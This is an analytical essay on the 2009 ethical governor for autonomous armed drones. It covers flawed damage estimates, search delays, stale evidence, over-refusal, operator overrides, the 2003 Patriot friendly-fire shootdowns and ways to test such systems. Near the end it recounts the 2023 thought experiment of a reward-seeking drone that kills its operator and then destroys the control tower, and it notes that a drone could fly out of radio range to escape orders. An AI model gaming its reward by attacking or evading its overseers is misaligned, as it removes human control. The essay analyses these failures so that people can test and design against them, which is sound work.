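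The published formula would also fail if a programmer copied it literally. It gives friendly casualties infinite weight, so when there are none it includes the term 0 × ∞ (omitted above). In standard computer arithmetic, the result is "not a number", and any test of whether that exceeds a limit returns false. The program would therefore never disable a weapon. The simulated helicopter did lose its weapons, so the running program must have handled this case differently.

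The same comparison works as a test before deployment. Testers can fire real weapons at instrumented buildings and dummies, and use the measured damage as the oracle. They should pay particular attention to the positions the search selects, because choosing the lowest of many uncertain estimates favours positions whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose 100 positions would each cause two deaths on average, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.75 deaths, when the true figure is two. An estimator that is right on average over all positions can therefore be badly wrong about the one the search selects.

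Real estimators may also have systematic errors. Defense Daily, a defence trade publication, quotes an argument for recalibrating the US method if it consistently underestimates civilian casualties in some kinds of strike. Recalibration requires investigators to find out how many people actually died. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the method's values are not "ground truth". They also note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, which better blast models will not prevent.

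### Whether a table can judge proportionality

Many lawyers would object to the necessity table even if every estimate in it were perfect. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and reasonable commanders can disagree about whether the same strike would cause excessive harm. Nallur's doubts about governors and proportionality apply most strongly here, because the table only provides a limit that someone set earlier.

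Defenders can reply that commanders already rely on formal estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) appeared in the same year as the prototype and replaced a 2007 manual. Under the 2015 edition, planners compared the casualty estimate with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" in the rules of engagement, which looks a lot like a row of the necessity table.

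The reply works for predicting damage, because calculating how far fragments will travel is a technical task that people already do with tables and software. It works less well for deciding whether the damage is acceptable. In the US method, a strike with an estimate above the cut-off goes to a special review, and the commander may give other factors more weight than the estimate. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents its method as a "decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". With the governor, nobody reconsiders the answer once it has been looked up.

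The United States also moved away from fixed limits when it removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, a change that Defense Daily describes as disputed. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that the values forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable before entering a theatre. The Pentagon maintained that its estimation process was rigorous and routinely updated. If Holewinski is right, the necessity table has some value, because planners who fill it in have to state their limits openly. But that value comes from people discussing the limits, and they would need to repeat the discussion when circumstances changed.

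In the journal *Existenz*, Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to reduce the uncertainty that AI systems add to proportionality judgements. He recommends better algorithms and training, so that commanders can recognise a system's flaws. With an autonomous weapon, commanders have to apply that training before launch, when they choose the table and the area in which the weapon may use it. They can reasonably decide in advance about a tank column in an empty desert. In a city, a score of 2 for "small convoys" might cover both trucks bringing ammunition to a battle and empty trucks driving away from it, although the advantage of destroying each would be very different.

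## Decisions that cannot be carried out, come too late or block too much

A governor can estimate the damage correctly and still permit a strike that the drone can't perform, or permit one after the facts have changed. It can also refuse so many lawful strikes that nobody wants to use the weapon. The 2009 simulations provide little evidence about these failures because the published report gives no timings and no count of wrongly refused strikes.

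### Strikes the drone cannot perform

The 2009 search doesn't limit its release positions to those that the aircraft can reach in time. An aircraft making a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ follows a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drone flying at 70 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees therefore needs a radius of about 865 metres, and reversing course takes it 39 seconds. If the governor selects a position 500 metres behind the drone, a convoy travelling at 15 metres a second will have moved nearly 600 metres before the drone is even pointing the right way. The governor's model treats the position as a point on a map and leaves out how the aircraft flies.

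A spent weapon causes a similar mismatch. The simulated drone carries two guided bombs, so the governor shouldn't select a bomb for a third convoy. The search in the listing ends when no more weapon systems are "available", but the listing doesn't define the word. If a programmer counts every type of weapon fitted at take-off as available, the governor will permit a strike with a bomb the drone no longer has. This is harmless if nothing is fired, but dangerous if the controller fires a different weapon instead, because the governor approved the damage estimate for the bomb.

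The codified keys that Musandu proposed would catch this, since they list the weapons left. His protocol also lets one weapon hand a target to another that carries a more suitable payload. For moving targets, he usually wants an extra robot present to keep the target in view during the handover. Handing over the target gets around the problem of an empty rack, but it makes the decision depend on a second vehicle, whose record of its own fuel and weapons might be wrong.

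The order to take a prisoner depends on people the governor doesn't control. The 2009 algorithm notifies friendly forces but doesn't wait for a reply or check that anyone is near enough to come. A wounded man may die where he fell, while the log records that the governor followed all its rules. If he recovers and picks up his rifle, the listing has no step for reversing his non-combatant status. A better design would treat the notice as a request, wait for an acknowledgement and tell the commander if none arrived.

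### When a safe plan is only almost carried out

Small errors in carrying out a plan matter because the search often selects positions close to a limit. Suppose a bomb damages buildings within 500 feet, and the governor plans for it to land 600 feet from a hospital. If the drone is flying at about 230 feet a second and releases the bomb one second late, and the guidance doesn't correct the error, the bomb could land about 370 feet from the hospital, well within the damage radius.

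A lawful plan can also become unsafe if one step is missed. For example, a strike on a convoy may be acceptable only if friendly troops first close the road to civilian traffic. If the troops never receive the message and the drone attacks anyway, it may kill everyone on a passing bus. The governor should permit the strike only after it receives confirmation that the road is closed.

Flight tests show that an aircraft can behave differently from its model even when the software works as intended. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a safety filter that they installed on a modified F-16 and tested in flight in September 2024. The filter adjusts a pilot's commands to keep the aircraft within set limits. In one test, it had to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The filter never commanded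 more than 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g.

Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. Their model includes a delay, but the modeled load approaches the commanded value and never exceeds it. Either the aircraft behaved in a way the model omits or the sensors added some error. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. An excess of a fraction of a g does not harm a pilot, but a proportionally similar error could destroy a protected building if a governor had chosen a release position with no margin.

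An aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to avoid crossing them. In another of the F-16 tests, the filter enforced a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet. An aircraft in a steep dive at 18,800 feet is still above the minimum but can't pull up in time. A governor that checks only the present position would detect no violation until the aircraft crossed the limit. The same could happen to a drone that flies towards the edge of its mission area on an attack run and then receives an order to hold fire. Holding fire prevents the strike but doesn't stop the drone from leaving the area.

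Whether a decision can be carried out also depends on the rest of the mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose planners sometimes gave faulty commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel. Monitors that checked only for immediate dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could finish its mission raised the success rate from about 44% to 73%. An equivalent monitor on an armed drone would predict when a lawful attack run will leave too little fuel to fly home without crossing a forbidden zone.

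With the better monitor, the mission still failed in 30 runs. The monitor had triggered its fallback in all of them, slowing the car and keeping it in lane, but in 24 the car also violated a basic safety limit. Detecting a bad command is therefore not enough if the vehicle has no good alternative by then. A governor's null response needs the same scrutiny, because the drone still has to fly somewhere after it holds fire.

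### How long a ruling takes

Checking the rules for a single strike is quick, but the search for a weapon and position repeats the check many times. With 4 weapons, 10,000 release positions and 20 rules, the governor may have to make

4 × 10,000 × 20 = 800,000 checks.

At one microsecond each, these take 0.8 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) moves 12 metres, enough to carry it out of a kill zone or alongside a school bus.

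These figures are illustrative, and the real total depends on the outcome. The 2009 search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it might permit a strike after 200,000 checks, or 0.2 seconds. It takes the full 0.8 seconds only if it tries all four weapons. The improved search suggested in the previous section compares every weapon before choosing, so it would take 0.8 seconds each time. The extra time is probably worth it for a less harmful strike, provided the governor checks the scene again afterwards.

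Checking the rules may also take less time than estimating the damage. If each of the 40,000 combinations of weapon and position needs a damage estimate that takes one millisecond, the estimates add 40 seconds, during which the vehicle moves another 600 metres. Halving the spacing between positions in two dimensions quadruples the number of positions, and so quadruples the time the estimates take.

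Designers can save time by sampling a limited set of options, as the later version of Winfield's consequence engine did, according to the survey by Dennis and Fisher. But a sample might miss the only position from which a strike would be lawful, and the governor would then wrongly refuse the strike. Designers can also set a deadline and use the best acceptable position found by then. The strike would cause no more harm than permitted, though a longer search might have found a position that spared more people.

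Measured times from civilian robots suggest that one microsecond per check is optimistic for general-purpose software. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an ethics layer for a care robot with nine rules of the SLEEC type described earlier. Across 750 test cases, the layer took an average of 76.1 milliseconds to turn a change in the robot's situation into an instruction. The engine that evaluated the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of this, and most of the rest was spent processing and passing messages between programs.

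De Sanctis and colleagues reasonably call the delay negligible for a robot that reminds patients to exercise, where the engine ran once for each decision. A governor searching 40,000 combinations would run it 40,000 times, which would take 67 seconds at 1.68 milliseconds each. The vehicle would travel a kilometre in that time. More rules would slow the search further, since doubling the number of clauses nearly quadrupled the engine's running time. A purpose-built engine would be much faster, but its developers would have to demonstrate that.

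Richer forms of ethical reasoning can be slower still. The service robot in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) weighs its users' ranked preferences against each other. In a stress test with up to 100 preferences in each profile, it took one to two seconds to decide. A person standing in front of a robot can wait that long, but a vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second would move 15 to 30 metres in that time.

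### Evidence that expires

The 2009 governor gathers fresh evidence for each proposal, but that evidence can be out of date by the time the weapon explodes. Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", because the program acts on a fact that has changed since it was checked.

The table follows one strike, using the search time from above and invented figures for the other stages.

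| Stage | Duration | Distance covered at 15 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the camera image | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Searching for a weapon and position | 0.8 s | 12 m |
| Flying to the release position | 20 s | 300 m |
| Bomb in the air | 25 s | 375 m |
| Total | 46 s | 690 m |

A guided bomb may follow its target during this time, but the people around the target also move. In the prototype's hypothetical figures, a guided bomb may kill civilians up to 2,000 feet (610 metres) away. A bus 690 metres from the convoy when the camera takes its picture is outside that circle, so the damage estimate doesn't count its passengers. If the convoy has stopped, the bus could be beside it when the bomb lands. Every assertion was true when the governor checked it. A faster computer would hardly help, because the search takes less than one second of the 46.

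*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists changes after launch among the possible causes of failure. It separates changes in the environment from changes in the context for lethal force. The bus is a change in the environment. A ceasefire that begins while the drone is flying to its release position is a change in the context. It removes the reason for the strike without changing what the cameras record, so the drone has to receive a message about it.

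UNIDIR also says such weapons are likely to be "tightly coupled", with no slack between one step and the next. A delay in the classifier delays the search, and the drone may then reach its release position with a ruling based on an old picture. Designers can add slack by giving each assertion an expiry time. A time stamp, such as the one in Musandu's keys, helps only if the software compares it with the clock and rejects old records. The time limit needs to be shorter for a fact like "no civilians nearby", which may be false in five seconds, than for the presence of a church, which will still be there in an hour.

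The governor can also allow for movement by widening the area it checks. To include anyone who could drive into the casualty circle during the 46 seconds, it would have to check everywhere within 1,300 metres of the target (610 + 690). That area is about 4.5 times the size of the original circle, and in a town it would almost certainly contain people. A governor that compensated for its delay in this way would block many strikes that would have harmed nobody.

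### A bottleneck or a choke

Musandu criticizes Arkin's governor as a bottleneck, arguing that the extra step slows the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (which military writers call the OODA loop) and that the governor may become a "choke" on legitimate attacks.

He bases the second complaint on an expectation that the governor will have too few constraints, because there are more situations in the world than programs to deal with them. Missing obligations would make the 2009 governor block too much, because it needs an obligation before it lets the drone fire. If the orders mention convoys, tanks and groups of soldiers but not a lone rocket launcher, the drone will not attack the launcher, even if the strike would be lawful. Missing prohibitions would have the opposite effect and make the governor block too little.

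Arkin's group wanted an independent check before each shot and designed the governor so that it could be added to different controllers. The check therefore doesn't depend on the controller being well designed. Musandu objects that a weapon which needs such a check must be indiscriminate without it, and that an autonomous system shouldn't be expected to need one. This isn't convincing, since pilots use checklists because competent people make mistakes, and Musandu's own protocol cancels actions when its rules conflict.

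He offers no test data for either complaint, and the 2009 report has none to refute them. The complaint about delay applies less to the rule check, which can be very fast, than to the search for a position, which any weapon that tries to limit harm needs in some form. His complaint about over-restriction deserves more attention, because small error rates add up across many rules. Suppose each of 20 prohibitions wrongly blocks 3% of lawful strikes, independently of the others. A lawful strike then has a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of passing them all, so the governor refuses about 46% of the strikes it should allow. It refuses fewer if the rules tend to err on the same strikes. Testing one rule at a time would not reveal the combined error rate.

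### Why users might switch rules off

The more often a governor blocks lawful strikes, the less a refusal tells an operator about whether a strike is unlawful. Suppose a controller proposes 1,000 strikes that the orders require, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are not. The governor blocks 45 of the unlawful strikes, but also 190 (20%) of the lawful ones. The operator would then see 235 refusals, 81% of them wrong.

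This operator could reasonably conclude that refusals are usually mistakes. Under pressure, an operator might use the override to switch off a rule after the tenth pointless refusal. But switching off every rule involved would also allow the 45 unlawful strikes that the governor had blocked. A governor that blocks too much can therefore protect fewer people than a less cautious one that operators leave on.

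The evidence that people would behave this way is indirect, because no governor is known to be in service and there are no soldiers to observe. But designers of comparable systems treat over-restriction as a serious fault. Singletary and colleagues argue that cautious safety trips may no longer be acceptable where aircraft and robots have to operate close to their limits, because they can stop the machines from achieving their goals. Some existing systems take control away from the pilot and switch entirely to a backup manoeuvre. The F-16 filter instead blends the pilot's command with the backup, and does not intervene when the aircraft is far from a limit. Its designers also tuned the backup manoeuvre using pilots' comments on how it felt.

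That is good evidence that engineers worry about intrusive safety systems, but it doesn't measure how often users disable them. The blending also has no obvious equivalent for a governor. A filter can give a pilot 4 g when he asks for 6, but a governor can't partly release a bomb. The closest it can come is to offer a smaller weapon or a different release position, and to explain which rule blocked the original request.

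### Testing the governor with the vehicle

Average speed is a poor guide to whether a ruling will arrive in time. The safety check in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) took 0.0281 milliseconds on average, but its slowest run took 4.13 milliseconds, about 147 times as long, though this still fitted easily into the controller's 50-millisecond cycle. In the care robot, the rule engine's slowest run took 64 milliseconds, 38 times its average. Most of the slow runs came just after the software started, which would be a problem for a drone that has to make its first decision soon after a restart.

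The slowest run testers observe may not be the slowest possible. Worst-case execution time analysis tries to find an upper limit on running time by examining the program and the processor together. Engineers set a maximum number of repetitions for every loop, such as those over weapons, positions, rules and detected people, then calculate the slowest route through the code. The 2009 search suits this method if the number of positions is limited, because its structure is fixed. Replanning also needs a limit. The prototype's rule interpreter may be harder to analyse because it is written in Lisp, and Lisp programs often pause to clear unused memory.

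Testers use hardware-in-the-loop trials to check whether the calculated limits hold on the real machine. They connect the actual governor computer to a simulated aircraft and to simulated sensors that supply data at the real rate. They can then fill the scene with hundreds of people, heat the processor or slow the radio link, and measure the time from each camera image to the release command. They should also compare the simulated aircraft's position when it released the bomb with the position the governor had planned.

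De Sanctis and colleagues came close to this arrangement. They used the computer on a small wheeled robot to supply simulated conditions and receive the resulting instructions over Wi-Fi. The ethics software ran on a powerful workstation, so its speed is a poor guide to how it would perform on a drone's processor. All 750 instructions matched the expected ones, which shows that the software followed its rules correctly in a live system, but not that the rules were right.

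Reachability analysis addresses the infeasible positions. It calculates every state the aircraft could reach within a given time, allowing for its speed, turning circle and fuel. The governor can then search only the release positions inside that set. The F-16 filter uses a related calculation to keep an escape route open. It simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state x. The state counts as safe only if

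min { h_b(x_T), min h(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T } ≥ 0.

Here x_t is the predicted state t seconds into the manoeuvre, h is negative whenever the aircraft breaks a limit, and h_b is negative unless the aircraft has finished the manoeuvre safely by time T. The aircraft must therefore be able to turn away without ever breaking a limit. A drone on an attack run could use the same test to check that it can still abandon the run.

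*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* explains that calculating the reachable states during operation makes good use of the current situation but burdens a small computer. Results calculated in advance are quick to use but more cautious, so the system refuses more actions that would have been safe.

The flight tests also show why testers must define success carefully. The F-16 filter completed all 14 test points over five flights, even when pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report this as a 100% success rate, although the measured load passed its limit. For a governor, testers should decide beforehand whether a bomb that lands 20 feet inside a protected zone counts as a failure. (It should.)

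In fault injection, testers break something on purpose. Tsai and Hariri specify each fault by its type, start time, duration, severity and the harm they expect it to cause. To test a governor, testers could report a spent bomb to it as loaded, delay the position signal by three seconds, drop the order to friendly forces or freeze the camera image while its time stamps keep advancing. The frozen image is especially useful because a governor that checks only the time stamps will accept it as current.

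### A fresh check before release

The governor should repeat its tests just before the weapon leaves the aircraft. It doesn't need to repeat the search, because one weapon and one position have already been selected. Testing 20 rules therefore takes only 20 checks, or 20 microseconds at the earlier rate, plus a new damage estimate and a new image. The tests should confirm the target's identity, the weapon's presence and the aircraft's actual position. If any test fails, the governor should hold fire.

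In the bus example, a fresh check at release leaves only the 25 seconds of the bomb's fall unchecked. The governor would have to search within 985 metres of the target, an area about 2.6 times the original circle instead of 4.5 times. The fresh check catches people who have already arrived and lets the governor use a smaller margin, but it can't protect someone who drives into the area unexpectedly after release.

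To test whether a governor responds to late changes, testers can wait until it has permitted a strike and then change the scene at random moments. For example, a bus might arrive, the target might leave the kill zone or a commander might cancel the order. For each change, testers record whether the weapon stayed on the aircraft and how late a change the governor could still catch. They should also include harmless changes. If a vehicle drives along the edge of a kill zone, errors in its measured position may make it appear to cross the line several times a second, and a badly designed check could cancel every attack on it.

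### Counting wrong refusals

To measure false suppression, testers need cases in which a strike is lawful and the orders require it. Military lawyers can judge a set of recorded or simulated scenes without seeing the governor's output. Where they agree, their judgement is the test oracle. Where they disagree, testers should report the governor's answers separately, since neither answer is clearly an error. The false suppression rate is then

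wrongly blocked strikes / all strikes that were lawful and required.

Tsai and Hariri use the same kind of measure for their driving monitor, the share of feasible commands that it rejected. This ranged from 1% to 11% depending on how far ahead the monitor looked, but it didn't rise steadily with the distance. The success rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs for each setting, and the figures are too rough to show which setting is best.

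Testers must include unlawful strikes too, because a governor that permits everything has a false suppression rate of zero. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a language model that judges written descriptions of actions. The design would move a robot arm to a safe position if the estimated risk was too high. The model wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable actions (22%) and missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable ones (33%). The paper describes the governor as conservative, but the model's error rate was higher for unacceptable actions than for acceptable ones, which the overall accuracy of about 73% does not show. The experiment tested short texts rather than scenes from a robot's sensors, so it is a better example of how to report errors than of what a governor could achieve.

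Testers should also record which rule caused each wrong refusal. Suppose a governor blocks 40 of 200 lawful and required strikes, 30 of them because of the rule about cultural landmarks. The lawyers may find that the evidence generator counts anything within a kilometre of a landmark as "near" it. They could base the distance on the weapon's blast instead, then run the unlawful cases again to make sure the narrower rule still blocks them.

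## Harm to operators and friendly forces

A governor that enforces only the laws of war may protect civilians better than it protects its own side's soldiers. Those laws limit what armed forces may do to their enemies and to people outside the fighting, but they contain no rule against hitting friendly troops by mistake. A ban on attacking non-combatants doesn't cover friendly soldiers, because they are combatants. Armies prevent friendly fire through their own orders and procedures, so someone would have to add a prohibition on it to the governor's rules of engagement.

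The 2009 design gives friendly troops some protection even without that rule. The drone fires only if an obligation applies, and an order to engage enemy convoys doesn't apply to a convoy that the drone correctly identifies as friendly. But if the classifier labels the convoy as enemy, the obligation applies, and a prohibition on attacking friendly targets doesn't prevent the attack, just as a rule against attacking civilians didn't protect the mislabelled farmers.

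The prohibition works better if it draws on separate evidence. For example, it could forbid strikes within 500 metres of any position that friendly troops have reported, and all strikes near the front when the latest report is more than a minute old. The second rule keeps the protection in place when a radio breaks, but it also stops the drone from helping troops who may badly need it.

Friendly troops can also die because a weapon holds fire. A robot that has no need to protect itself can wait, but if it is guarding a patrol, the soldiers bear the risk. Arkin and colleagues allow for a robot to defend soldiers, but the 2009 governor would let it fire only if planners had written an obligation that covered the case.

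Supporters of governors expect them to reduce friendly fire. Klincewicz, a critic, describes their argument that battle fatigue and emotional disturbance can lead soldiers to fire on their own side, while machines don't suffer from either. That may be right about incidents that begin with panic, but a lack of emotion doesn't help when the weapon misidentifies its target. Someone who tampers with a weapon could also turn it on its owners.

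### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot had no ethical governor, but the cases show what can happen when people supervise a weapon that identifies targets for them.

Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

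The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF), as MIT Technology Review explains. IFF should have caught the mistake, but it failed. According to CNAS, the battery was in a mode that required human approval, and the operator accepted the software's classification and authorised the shot. The Register (2004) reported the British findings, which also blamed an inexperienced crew that relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it identify the Tornado.

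Commanders then put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted to check again before the system could fire. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system could fire as soon as the launchers were ready. An interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker found the fighter while searching for the missile, but CNAS says the reason is still unclear.

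The standby order was meant to prevent another accident, but it gave the "ready" command two meanings. The director used it to mean "prepare", and in automatic mode it also meant "fire".

These were two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of those flights. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights under the same conditions would have had only about a 5% chance of producing a shootdown, so a trial without one would have been weak evidence of safety.

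Tests and exercises had already revealed both kinds of fault. The Defense Science Board reported that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had revealed errors in classifying aircraft and missiles, but that this information had not reached the crews' training. An Army inquiry criticised that training for relying on "rote drills". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in tracking the wider air picture had atrophied.

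An operator who doubted the software's label might also have had no other source to consult. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be very much alone on the battlefield, and that even its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

### Whether more human control is the answer

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about supervision, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events and slow to take back control from a system that has been running by itself. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them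 to.

The two positions are compatible. Better displays and links would give operators information to base a decision on, and Hawley's preferred training, which includes hard and ambiguous cases, would help them use it. But neither would make a person a dependable last check in every case. CNAS wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. A year later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the test script. His account is more convincing because it describes what happened after the changes.

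CNAS still makes a good case for keeping a person involved, because a faulty fully autonomous weapon could repeat its mistake until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could make the same mistake at the same time. In 2003, people stepped in after each shootdown, but too late to save the aircraft that had been hit.

In the second intervention, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This was dangerous because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot at.

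### Approvals and overrides in the 2009 design

People have two main jobs in the Georgia Tech architecture. They approve the mission beforehand and can overrule the governor during it. A component called the responsibility advisor manages both. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, then selects a mission that a commander has already authorised. The advisor displays each obligation in plain English, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one by one. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

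During the mission, an override reverses the governor's ruling:

| Governor's ruling | Operator's action | Result | Who must authorise the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No override | Weapon cannot fire | Nobody |
| Hold fire | Override | Weapon can fire | Two people |
| Fire | No override | Weapon can fire | Nobody |
| Fire | Override | Weapon cannot fire | The operator alone |

Two people must authorise a forbidden strike, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read and acknowledge each violated rule, and the system reports the override to higher authorities and legal counsel. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out the option to authorise forbidden strikes, so that an override could only stop the weapon from firing. Changing the permanent rules requires the separate two-key permission described earlier, and operators must acknowledge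 in writing any changes made since their training.

Operator approval can fail as a safeguard if operators trust the system too much. An operator who has approved the same obligations before 20 uneventful missions may approve the next set without noticing that a kill zone now includes a road that friendly troops use. The operator's name on the form would show who was responsible, but not whether they understood the orders.

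Haste can also cause failures. If a proposed strike violates five rules and each explanation takes eight seconds to read, the operator needs 40 seconds to read them before a superior can begin. If a patrol is under fire, both may tick the boxes without reading the explanations. The superior is also a weak second check if he relies on the same screen and radio call as the operator. Urgent attempts to protect friendly troops have led to terrible mistakes before. Devitt and colleagues describe the 2015 US strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan as an operation in defence of forces on the ground. The hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list.

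Operators may also misread a warning. Where a person controls the weapon directly, the design includes a recommended "two-trigger" pull. The first pull brings up a warning about any violation, and only then can the operator fire. An operator who thinks the weapon has failed to respond might pull the trigger again.

The override has a similar problem because it reverses whatever the governor is currently ruling. Suppose the governor permits a strike, and the operator notices a friendly truck and presses "override" to stop the strike. If the governor receives the truck's position at the same moment and changes its ruling to "hold fire", the override would reverse that ruling and enable the weapon. The two-person requirement should prevent this, but only if the software checks it again when the ruling changes. A safer design would have one control that always stops the weapon and a separate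 one for requesting a forbidden strike.

Arkin and colleagues report only a small feasibility experiment with the advisor. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, one of them the cemetery muster, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the screens worked, but not how real operators would use them under pressure.

### When operator and machine make the same mistake

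The table by Devitt and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how a second check affects the outcome. It covers legally protected objects, but the same reasoning applies to friendly forces if commanders treat them as protected too. In the version below, the last two columns are hypothetical and give the percentage of protected or unprotected targets in each row, assuming that the operator and the machine each judge wrongly 10% of the time.

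| True status | Operator perceives | Machine perceives | Result | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Protection works | 81% | 86% |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Operator prevents the strike | 9% | 4% |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Machine prevents the strike | 9% | 4% |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protection fails | 1% | 6% |
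| Not protected | Protected | Protected | Both wrongly block the strike | 1% | 6% |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Operator wrongly blocks it | 9% | 4% |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Machine wrongly blocks it | 9% | 4% |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Lawful strike goes ahead | 81% | 86% |

The chance that both miss a protected target is

P(both miss) = P(operator misses) × P(machine misses, given that the operator misses).

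If the operator and the machine each miss 10% of targets and their errors are independent, both miss the same target 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). If the machine misses 60% of the targets that the operator misses, this rises to 6% (0.10 × 0.60). The machine's overall error rate is still 10% in the second case, because it misses only about 4.4% of the targets that the operator recognises. Testing the operator and the machine separately would give the same two error rates in both cases, although protection fails six times as often in the second.

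Independent errors block more lawful strikes than shared errors do. If two systems each mistake a lawful target for a protected one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will block 19% of lawful strikes (1 − 0.90 × 0.90). With the shared errors in the table, the figure falls to 14%. When the weapon is defending troops, blocking lawful strikes can also get those troops killed, because some of the strikes are against enemies who are about to fire.

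In the Tornado case, the operator's judgement depended on the machine's. If an operator always accepts the machine's label, the second check adds nothing, because the operator misses the same protected targets as the machine, which here means 10% of protected targets.

An operator can also make the same error as the machine without trusting it too much. If smoke obscures a friendly vehicle, the classifier and a person watching the same video may both misidentify it as hostile. Giving the operator another source of information, such as radio reports of friendly positions, would probably help more than a warning to be careful.

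### The simulated drone that never killed its operator

By virtually all accounts, the US Air Force never ran the simulation that news outlets around the world reported in June 2023, in which a drone killed its operator. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) traces the story to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences and killed the operator who kept stopping it. In his account, when the drone was instructed not to kill the operator, it destroyed the control tower instead.

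The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment and that "we've never run that experiment", though he still considered the outcome plausible. Wood argues that a real test with this result would have been a reason to fix the drone, since tests exist to find such faults. That is fair, but the story gives no evidence of how often a drone would behave this way.

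As a thought experiment, it does show the weakness of adding prohibitions one at a time, since a ban on killing the operator leaves the control tower unprotected. The 2009 governor has a stronger safeguard because it requires an obligation before any strike, and no sensible order would oblige a drone to attack its own control tower. The governor would block both attacks if the drone identified its targets correctly. But it checks only lethal actions, so it wouldn't stop the drone from flying out of radio range to avoid the operator's orders.

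### Testing people and machine together

Trials should use the soldiers who would operate the weapon and include long, uneventful shifts. After several hours of routine traffic, an operator might have ten seconds to decide about a doubtful target. Testers can measure overtrust by giving two groups the same cases and showing the machine's label to only one of them. If 15% of operators misjudge a friendly vehicle without the label, and 70% do so when the machine wrongly labels it hostile, the label has caused most of the errors in the group that saw it.

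Testers should then inject identification failures without telling the crew. They can switch off a friendly aircraft's IFF, create a false missile track or delay a patrol's position report. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and governor trials should include them too. The trials should also include real attacks with the same features, such as an enemy aircraft that gives no IFF reply, so that a crew can't pass by refusing every shot.

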